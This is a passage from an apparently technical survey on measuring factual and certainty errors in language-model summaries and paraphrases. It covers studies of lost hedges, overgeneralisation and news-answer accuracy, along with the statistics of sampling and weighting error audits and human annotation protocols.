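The 97% partly reflects the design of the task. The model could mostly copy the content of each statement from the record, but it had to work out many of the dates. Every statement also needed a time label, whereas an ordinary summary leaves many facts undated. Some errors also depend on the labelling rules, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can impose artificial timing on lasting facts, such as a patient's sex. Other labels matter more. For example, the label "before admission" would have hidden that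 one patient became depressed during the hospital stay.

The study also provides a newer measurement of how well a model can find time errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the same labels and reported 602 time errors, almost the same number as the human reviewers, but it found just under two-thirds of the errors they had identified. It missed 169 of the 175 unjustified dates for medication and personal details. It also reported 200 errors that the reviewers had not recorded, most of which concerned date ranges or dates that were too coarse, where the boundary between codes is unclear.

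In a final test, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the corrected timelines into prose summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 262 errors in the summaries, 257 of which concerned time, but the human reviewers upheld only 39. One summary accounted for 100 of the reported errors, of which the reviewers upheld five. The reviewers checked only the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro reported, so the 39 do not include any that it missed.

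## Paraphrases that change the meaning

A distorted paraphrase reproduces the names, numbers and dates in a passage correctly but misreports its certainty, scope or relations. For example, the summary of the drug trial left out "may" and "mild".

### Rewording, distortion and invention

An annotator can test whether a sentence is a distorted paraphrase by trying to repair it. If restoring or replacing a few words turns it into a fair version of a particular passage, it is a distorted paraphrase of that passage. "The drug helps patients with hypertension" needs only the two missing words. No small edit can repair "The Norwood Heart Fund paid for the trial", because nothing in the passage concerns funding, so that claim is an invented fact.

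The amount of rewording is a poor guide to whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning. "People whose blood pressure is slightly high might benefit from the treatment" shares few words with the passage, but the passage establishes it, whereas "The drug helps patients with mild hypertension" is wrong even though it copies nearly all of the passage's wording.

Some sentences combine a restatement with an addition, as when a model restated a French citizen's proposal to tax large engines and added a reason for it. Only the restated part can be a distorted paraphrase. If the only fault in a restatement is a wrong figure or date, the narrower label for that error applies.

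A paraphrase can also be too weak. Changing "the drug lowered blood pressure" to "the drug may have lowered blood pressure" adds a doubt that isn't in the evidence. Narrowing the scope is often harmless. For example, if every participant finished the trial, every woman in it did too. Averages are an exception, because an average fall of 6 mmHg among all the adults doesn't mean that the women had the same average fall.

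### Seven forms

The pairs below add some details to the drug trial. Each output differs from the evidence in one respect.

| Form | Evidence | Output | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The drug may cause headaches | The drug causes headaches | Left open |
| Scope | The participants preferred tablets to injections | Patients everywhere preferred tablets to injections | Left open |
| Correlation to cause | Participants who slept longer had lower blood pressure | Longer sleep lowered participants' blood pressure | Left open |
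| Lost negation | The drug did not affect heart rate | The drug affected heart rate | Contradicted |
| Reversed relation | Nausea was more common on placebo than on the drug | Nausea was more common on the drug than on placebo | Contradicted |
| Dropped condition | The drug is safe if taken with food | The drug is safe | Left open |
| Past result to general rule | The drug lowered average systolic pressure in the trial | The drug lowers systolic pressure | Left open |

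Only the lost negation and the reversed relation contradict the evidence. The other five outputs could be true, so a verifier that checks only for contradictions would accept them.

### Measuring changes in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models change the certainty of a text when asked to reword it. Let x be the original text, y the model's version, and c a function that gives the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The change in certainty is

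δ(x, y) = c(y) − c(x)

δ is positive if the model made the text more certain and negative if it made it less certain. *Certainty distortion* is the share of pairs in a dataset for which δ is not zero. If a model raises the certainty of 30 sentences out of 100 and lowers the certainty of 20, certainty distortion is 50%, and the model raises certainty 1.5 times as often as it lowers it.

This measure concerns only how sure a text sounds. It doesn't depend on whether the claim is true or how confident the model is.

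The difficulty is in estimating δ. Older programs score each text separately, and they give most scientific sentences such high scores that they can't detect an increase. One program gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly:

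1. The judge receives the texts as "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which is the original.
2. It considers the signs of certainty in each text, then picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.
3. It repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order, because models can favour whichever text comes first or second.
4. If the two verdicts agree on the direction but not the strength, the milder one counts. If they disagree on the direction, the pair counts as a tie.

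To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 people to compare 240 pairs in the same way, and kept the answers of the 129 who passed quality checks. People often disagreed about certainty, so the researchers compared each person's answers with the average of the others' answers, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. People scored 0.34 on average, and the judge scored 0.47.

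The judge therefore predicts the average reader's judgment at least as well as one typical person does, but that is a modest standard, and any single verdict may be wrong. Because even a slight difference counts as distortion, the judge's mistakes could inflate the totals. The balance between raised and lowered certainty is more reliable, since random mistakes should occur in both directions.

### Rates by model and task

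The main test used single sentences, which give a model little chance to add other material. Belem and colleagues used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a phrase such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

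| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

In one X-ray report, the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range. The model wrote "The heart is a normal size", which removes both the doubt and the warning that the heart was nearly too large.

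Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific findings, however, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it.

A heavily hedged sentence has more room to become certain than to become doubtful, which could produce such an imbalance by itself. Belem and colleagues checked this by comparing equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty sentences. On the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the low-certainty sentences but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the high-certainty ones.

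The style of the task also mattered. When writing news, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used phrases such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", whereas GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the source's "We find". Journalistic convention doesn't seem to fully explain the changes, because the judge found a change in certainty in only 23.9% of human-written news texts about the same findings. This comparison is rough, since the journalists may have had other information and aims.

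Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they already believe and weaken those they doubt. They found no meaningful correlation between a model's belief in a claim and the change in the claim's certainty.

### Repeated rewriting, larger models and prompts

Text often passes through several rewrites, for example from a report to a summary to an email. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a text five times in succession, working from its own previous version each time, and compared each version with the original. For the scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first version, but for the X-ray sentences it built up over successive versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of these sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The X-ray reports contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per word, which gave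 the models more to remove.

Larger models did not solve the problem. The table shows the results for news rewriting, with the share of lowered certainty calculated from the other two figures:

| Model | Any change | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
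| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of claims about as often as its smallest version did, but it lowered the certainty twice as often as it raised it. The tendency to sound too sure is therefore common but not universal. All of these models are weaker than the best ones now available.

The rates were lower for whole documents. When the five original models reworked 500 scientific abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the source. They raised the certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as preliminary because they have not validated the matching step against human judgments.

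For the scientific findings, they also tried prompts with added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the original certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal. Someone who measured only the average change in certainty might therefore conclude that the prompt had worked, even though about 40% of the sentences still misstated how sure the source was.

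### Overgeneralised summaries of science

A summary can keep a claim's hedges and still change its scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science and psychology journals.

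Two researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in the originals and the summaries:

- A **generic** describes a whole category without saying how many members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A **present-tense result** extends a finding beyond the people studied, as when "lowered" becomes "lowers".
- A **recommendation** turns a finding into advice.

A text counted as "generalized" if it had at least one of these. In one case, the original reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the period and the comparison with placebo.

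One prompt asked for a plain summary, another for a summary written step by step, and a third for a summary without inaccuracies. The table gives the share of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that contained a generalised conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
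| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled their odds across the whole study. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies makes them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. The effect may depend on the wording or the type of error, since general instructions to be faithful reduced distortion in Belem and colleagues' study.

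The three Claude models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested were the main exception to the overall pattern, as none of their summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. The evidence is strongest for Claude 2, as only 19% of its summaries of the medical abstracts contained generalised conclusions. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 40%, almost the same as the 41% for ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee count among the models that overgeneralise. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was faithful.

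Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models with human experts who summarise medical research for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries of the 100 articles were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7).

Odds are the share of texts with a feature divided by the share without it, so a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of shares. For example, Llama 3.3's odds were 39 times those of the original abstracts, but when it summarized medical abstracts with the plain prompt, its share was 89% against 20% for the originals, or about four and a half times as high.

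A larger problem is that the measure depends heavily on tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. In all eight breakdowns the paper gives for older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense. Some of these switches hardly matter. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and a summary said that it "does not significantly increase" them. The study shows that models often present a past result as a general rule, but it doesn't show how often this would mislead a reader.

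The temperature setting had opposite effects in the two studies. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero increased certainty distortion in every model they tested. The studies used different models and measured different errors, so a low temperature is not a dependable fix.

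### Lost hedges in clinical notes

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b summarise 1,200 hospital documents for doctors and rewrite them for patients. In these documents, a program had marked 9,184 phrases that show how certain a finding is, such as "possible pneumonia".

With a basic prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty for 34% to 46% of the findings they still mentioned, and turned 38% to 45% into definite statements. They preserved the level of certainty less often when rewriting for patients than when summarising for doctors. Telling the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain helped, but the best preservation rate was only 62.5%.

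About a third of the marked phrases were denials such as "no evidence of", so these rates combine lost hedges with lost negations. Reviewers judged 82% of a sample of the program's markings correct.

The models' failure does not seem to come from an inability to recognise uncertainty. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one phrase at a time, it chose the right certainty level out of five in 78% of cases. BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity, did not reveal the problem. It was about 82% with both kinds of prompt, although the share of findings with the right certainty differed between them by 7 to 19 percentage points.

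The two studies give very different rates for the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 45% of the findings definite when Du and colleagues asked for a patient version, but changed the certainty of only 20% of the X-ray sentences that Belem and colleagues asked it to simplify. Du and colleagues counted only phrases with a marker of certainty or denial, whereas half of the X-ray sentences were not chosen for having one. A rate of lost hedges means little without the number of hedges in the original text.

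### Exaggeration by people

Human writers make the same kinds of change. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from British universities and 668 news stories with the journal articles behind them. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study, under the same title, with releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows how often each kind of text went further than the article:

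| Exaggeration | Press releases, 2011 | News, 2011 | Press releases, 2014–15 | News, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger or more direct advice | 40% | 36% | 51% | 55% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 39% | 27% | 49% |
| Animal or cell study applied to people | 36% | 47% | 21% | 33% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release. In the first study, 81% of stories overstated a causal claim if the release had done so, compared with 18% if it had not. Exaggerated releases were not significantly more likely to attract coverage. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that the share of releases overstating causes fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues had published their results, although other factors may explain the drop.

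Sumner and colleagues graded causal claims on a scale that runs from "is associated with" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". Later research that Bratton and colleagues cite found that readers don't consistently distinguish the first three. An audit could reasonably ignore a change from "is associated with" to "might increase", but not a change to "increases".

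These rates cannot be compared directly with those for language models, because they come from different texts and measure different changes. The human-written news in Belem and colleagues' study and the *Journal Watch* summaries are better comparisons because the researchers applied the same measure to people and models. In both cases, the people distorted less than the models did.

Coverage of Peters and Chin-Yee's study of how chatbots exaggerate scientific findings also misstates the study itself. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* states that models draw "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study measured whether conclusions were broader than the source, not whether they were accurate. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* includes Llama in the comparison with human experts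 and applies the result to all 4,900 summaries, but that comparison used only 600 model summaries, none by Llama.

The source may already overstate the research. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of claims in different parts of journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections. A summary can therefore be faithful to the abstract and still make stronger claims than the full paper.

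### Simplifying for lay readers

A common objection to these studies is that they count good editing as error, because writing for the public requires leaving out hedges and qualifications. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Bratton and colleagues likewise accept that a change of readership can justify wording advice differently. Peters and Chin-Yee reply that a person who asks only for a summary of a text should get its conclusions.

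Research on how people read such sentences gives the objection limited support. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 432 people rate research conclusions written as generics, in the past tense or with a hedge. Laypeople thought the generics applied more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. So laypeople, for whom writers most often remove qualifications, are also the most likely to take the result too broadly.

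When asked how to report a typical positive finding, 64% of the people chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment", but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was clearer for non-experts. Many people also found "might" too vague. This tested preferences, not summaries, but it suggests that lay readers don't need writers to remove all uncertainty.

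The objection holds in some cases. "These results suggest that the drug may possibly help" can become "the drug may help", because one hedge conveys the doubt. A writer can also leave out a technical detail that doesn't limit the claim, or change the tense where no reader would think the result applies more broadly. If the task is to give advice based on several sources, the writer may draw a conclusion that no single source states, as long as the evidence as a whole supports it.

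Simplifying a text does not justify turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", a correlation into a cause, or "safe if taken with food" into "safe". Each of these changes might affect what a reader does, and a patient who sees only the simplified text can't detect it. Plain language rarely requires such changes. "One trial suggests that the drug may help people with slightly raised blood pressure" is simple enough for most readers and keeps both the doubt and the limit to mild cases.

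## Sampling outputs and counting errors

An error rate is the number of errors divided by some measure of the text examined, such as the number of claims or summaries. Researchers choose which texts to examine and what to count, and either choice can change the rate severalfold.

### Which texts to examine

The error rate found in an audit depends on which systems and inputs were tested. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which write a doctor's notes from a recording or transcript of a consultation. It found at least one error, such as an invented name or a missing allergy, in 31.3% of 565 notes. The share was 43.4% for recorded British consultations with actors as patients, but 13.5% for one set of scenarios written for the study.

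The overall error rate also depends on how many notes each scribe contributes. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation while the others wrote one, and it had the lowest error rate, at 21.3% of notes compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the other two. Weighting the three scribes equally would have given an overall rate of about 35%.

An audit should record each system's version and settings and the date it was tested, because companies often update their products. Fox and colleagues could not find out which versions they had tested, so they reported only dates. An audit should also report how many inputs produced no output, since a system may fail most often on the hardest ones. The test inputs should be new to the developers, who will probably have fixed any errors they saw during development.

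### Rates per text, per claim and per 100 words

Suppose three systems each summarise the same 100 articles. One writes short summaries, one writes long, detailed summaries, and one writes long summaries with a lot of padding.

| | Short | Detailed | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | 5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total claims | 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims | 20 | 75 | 50 |
| Summaries with a wrong claim | 16 | 40 | 30 |
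| **Share of summaries with an error** | **16%** | 40% | 30% |
| **Share of claims that are wrong** | 4.0% | **3.0%** | 5.0% |
| **Wrong claims per 100 words** | 0.40 | 0.38 | **0.25** |

Each system is best on one of the three measures. The rate per summary is useful to someone who relies on whole summaries, but it favours systems that write less. The rate per claim compares short and long texts more fairly, although it depends on how finely the annotators split sentences into claims. The rate per 100 words does not require counting the correct claims, but a system can lower it by padding its text.

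Counting sentences or spans would give different results again, because neither matches claims one to one.

For a specific type of error, the best denominator is usually the number of places where it could occur. Ten wrong numbers in 1,000 claims is a rate of 1%, but if only 100 of those claims contain a number, 10% of the numerical claims are wrong.

Averaging error rates across summaries can also be misleading. If one summary has one wrong claim out of two and another has none out of 18, the average of their error rates is 25%, but only 5% of all the claims are wrong.

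Auditors also have to decide when two reports describe the same error. Fox and colleagues used a language model to search each note twelve times, mostly for a different type of error each time. A panel of models, including the one that did the searching, then checked the results. The 618 reports that passed this check represented about 265 distinct errors under one grouping method and 352 to 529 under another. Measuring the share of notes with an error avoids this problem, because finding the same error twice doesn't change the share.

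### Random, stratified and flagged-only samples

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the whole collection. The drawback is that reviewers have to check many claims to find rare errors. If 1% of claims are wrong, they have to check 500 to find about five errors.

Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups and draws separately from each, so that small but important groups appear in the sample. For example, a study of basketball summaries can group games by score margin to include both close and one-sided games. Auditors can also take more outputs from the groups where they expect more errors, provided they correct for this afterwards.

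Checking only the outputs that a program has flagged as faulty takes the least work. In *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a Microsoft system on summaries containing 630 key points. The system flagged 25 of those points, and a human reviewer confirmed that 15 contained errors, so 60% of the flags were right.

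That 60% figure doesn't show how many errors the system missed among the other 605 key points. If 1% of those were wrong, it missed about six errors and caught 71% of the total. If 5% were wrong, it missed about 30 and caught a third.

To estimate the missed errors, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the claims the program accepted. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), a clinician checked 89 accepted claims drawn at random and 11 that a second model had disputed. Two of the 89 and three of the 11 were wrong. The review should be blind, with accepted and flagged claims mixed together and the program's verdicts hidden, because reviewers may read a claim less carefully if they know it passed.

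The same applies to errors that a checking step has dismissed. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians a mix of confirmed and dismissed reports without saying which were which. The clinicians judged all 13 dismissed reports to be real errors. The checking models had rated all 13 as important, so this sample can't show how often the models were wrong to dismiss a report. The clinicians also accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so it is unclear whether they would have recognised a false alarm. Including some claims known to be correct would help to test this.

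### Weighting a stratified sample

If reviewers check a larger share of some strata than others, each checked claim has to stand for a different number of claims. Let N be the number of eligible claims in a stratum and n the number that reviewers check. The *inverse-probability weight* of each checked claim is

w = N / n

Suppose that a verifier accepts 1,800 claims and flags 200, and that reviewers check a random 100 from each group:

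| Stratum | Eligible claims | Checked | Weight | Wrong in sample | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,800 | 100 | 18 | 3 | 54 |
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | | 63 | 174 |

The estimated error rate is 174 out of 2,000, or 8.7%. Without weights it would be 63 out of 200, or 31.5%, because half the sample comes from the small group of flagged claims. The verifier caught an estimated 120 of the 174 errors, or 69%.

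The error profile needs the same weights. Suppose the three errors among the accepted claims are all distorted paraphrases, and the 60 among the flagged claims are 50 wrong numbers and 10 distorted paraphrases. Distorted paraphrases are then 13 of the 63 errors in the sample (21%), but 74 of the estimated 174 after weighting (43%). A team that ignored the weights would underestimate the share of distorted paraphrases, the type of error its verifier was worst at finding.

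Large weights also magnify uncertainty. Finding three errors in 100 accepted claims is compatible with a true rate of about 1.0% to 8.5%, or between 18 and 152 missed errors. If the estimate of 120 flagged errors is right, the verifier may have caught from 44% to 87% of the errors. Checking more of the accepted claims would narrow this range the most.

### Intervals for rare errors

Wang and colleagues also collected 500 outputs at random from production and benchmark systems, including ChatGPT. Two of the researchers found that 34 were faulty, or 6.8%. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If p is the proportion in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

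(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.068 and n = 500, the interval runs from 4.9% to 9.4%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works poorly when errors are rare. For two errors in 100 claims, its lower limit is below zero.

An interval covers only the uncertainty from random sampling. It doesn't account for errors the reviewers missed, or for differences between the systems in this sample and those a reader might use.

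The overall rate is fairly precise, but 34 faulty outputs are too few for a detailed error profile. Wang and colleagues sorted the errors into six main types, each either intrinsic (checkable against the source) or extrinsic (not verifiable from it). They report that new names and other entities accounted for only 5% of the intrinsic errors, and cite this as a reason to build a detector that looks for more than unfamiliar names. If there was about one error per faulty output, 5% is one or two errors. A type with two errors out of 34 could make up from 1.6% to 19% of all errors.

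A system may make errors even if a sample of its output contains none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. Finding no errors in 300 claims is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. To show that a system invents citations in fewer than one claim in 1,000, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 claims and find no invented citations.

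### Claims from the same document

These formulas assume that claims are independent, but claims from the same document usually aren't. If a system misreads the start date of a trial, it may also get the end date and the duration wrong. Some documents are also harder than others, for example because they contain a confusing table.

Let m be the number of claims checked per document, and let ρ be the correlation between errors in the same document. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, the claims in each document are either all right or all wrong. A sample of n claims then carries about as much information as

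n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent claims. With 20 claims from each of 30 documents and a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so 600 claims carry the information of about 207. If 5% of the 600 are wrong, the interval is not 3.5% to 7.0%, as it would be for independent claims, but about 2.8% to 8.9%.

Checking fewer claims per document across more documents gives more information. Five claims from each of 120 documents would give about as much information as 429 independent claims, though reviewers would have to read four times as many documents.

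When the correlation is unknown, auditors can use a *bootstrap*. A program repeatedly draws whole documents at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculates the error rate each time. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Fox and colleagues resampled whole consultations when estimating the share of 5,898 possible errors that their checking models had confirmed. The interval was 8.9% to 12.1%, twice as wide as the one that treated the possible errors as independent. The difference was small for the share of notes with an error, because each consultation had only about four notes.

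Clustering can also make a type of error look more common than it is. All 18 reports of a disease assigned to the wrong relative, for example, came from a single consultation. An audit should therefore give both the number of errors of each type and the number of documents containing them.

### The EBU and BBC audit of news answers

One of the largest audits by human reviewers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) carried out with the BBC. It involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, they put 30 questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster.

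The unit of counting was the whole answer. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and at least a minor issue in 81%. Sourcing issues were significant in 31% of answers, accuracy issues in 20% and missing context in 14%. The sourcing question mostly concerns faithfulness, because it covers whether the cited sources support the answer, but answers with no sources also failed it. The accuracy question concerns whether the answer is true.

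The overall figure combines assistants with very different results. The last column below uses the report's counts for the general question about factual accuracy and excludes the separate question about quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

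Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue. Without it, the overall rate of such answers would have been about 34% instead of 45%. However, Gemini had the fewest answers with significant factual inaccuracies.

The questions came from real searches by news audiences, and the organisers did not choose them for difficulty. They preferred questions on which many of the broadcasters had published material. They also had to settle the list early, which left out some fast-moving stories. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants lifted the block for the test. The results may therefore differ from what an ordinary user would get.

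The 2,709 answers are also far from independent, because they respond to only 30 questions, with about 90 answers per question. The share of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing ranged from 9% for a question about the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup to 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?". For estimating the error rate on news questions in general, even a correlation of 0.05 between answers to the same question would make the sample only as informative as about 500 independent answers.

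After the journalists had finished, project teams rechecked every issue rated significant. Because this recheck started from reported issues, it could remove false alarms but was poorly suited to finding issues the journalists had missed.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. There appears to be no 2026 edition so far, and in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures, which now describe old systems. The assistants had already been improving before the 2025 study. Among answers that the BBC assessed, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first study to 37%.

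Newer studies of AI and news report better results but measure different things. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots answered 88.1% of factual questions about recent news correctly. That test does not cover whether an answer's sources support it or whether it gives enough context.

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used a language model to check 41,331 summaries that three browsers wrote of news articles. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5% and left 14.7% unverified. Xia and colleagues conclude that such summaries are more accurate than earlier audits by human reviewers suggested.

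The difference in units explains at least part of the contrast. In a smaller sample that Xia and colleagues examined closely, the summaries averaged about ten sentences. If errors were spread at random, about 22% of summaries would contain at least one sentence that the article contradicted, and about 84% would contain at least one that it contradicted or did not fully support. The true shares are probably lower because errors tend to cluster, but they could still be far higher than the rates per sentence. The tasks also differ, because a browser summarises a page it already has, while an assistant has to find its sources.

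### Under-reporting of errors

Many papers on text generation don't count errors by type. Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) had planned to survey the errors made by natural language generation (NLG) systems, but found too little published information. Their paper, *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, examines papers from three specialist conferences, held in 2010, 2015 and 2020. Of the 71 papers that presented a system and could have included an error analysis, only five did, and more than half mentioned no errors in the output. The share with an analysis rose from none of 16 papers in 2010 to four of 35 in 2020.

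Overall scores are a poor substitute for error analysis, because two systems with similar scores can make very different mistakes. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that researchers are leaving out error analyses because they take time and space, and because conferences accept papers without them. They recommend that papers include a table of error types and their frequencies, a measure of how well the annotators agreed, and the annotation guidelines. They also recommend publishing the outputs and annotations, which would let other researchers recalculate the rates with a different unit.

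## Labelling errors with human annotators

Two careful annotators who check the same summary against the same evidence will often mark different errors. Clear instructions and a good procedure prevent some of these differences, but others remain however well the annotators work, so an audit also has to measure how often they agree.

### A labelling protocol

Annotators first need written rules that specify the evidence, the unit to label and the standard of support, and that settle borderline cases. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026) describes a typical borderline case. Two doctors mentioned a patient's altered mental state and history of cirrhosis, and the model's summary added a brain disorder caused by liver disease, a diagnosis neither doctor had stated. The raters labelled such inferences as hallucinations but did not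 report them as inaccurate.

Whether annotators should count a dropped attribution as an error depends on the purpose of the audit. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lets a summary state as fact whatever the document attributes to a clear source. An audit of distorted paraphrases would need a stricter rule, because "the minister said that crime had fallen" doesn't establish that crime fell.

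A pilot shows whether annotators read the rules in the same way. In *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023) gave all 12 annotators the same two practice tasks. Ding and colleagues also set a quiz on difficult cases. Researchers should compare the pilot labels, add the disputed cases to the rules and leave the pilot texts out of the results.

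During the main round, annotators should not see the names of the systems or any verifier's verdicts. Zhu, Qi and Lau removed the model names and showed the summaries in random order. Some labelling tools highlight the source passages that a program ranks as most relevant. This saves time, but an annotator who reads only the highlighted text may miss support elsewhere in the source.

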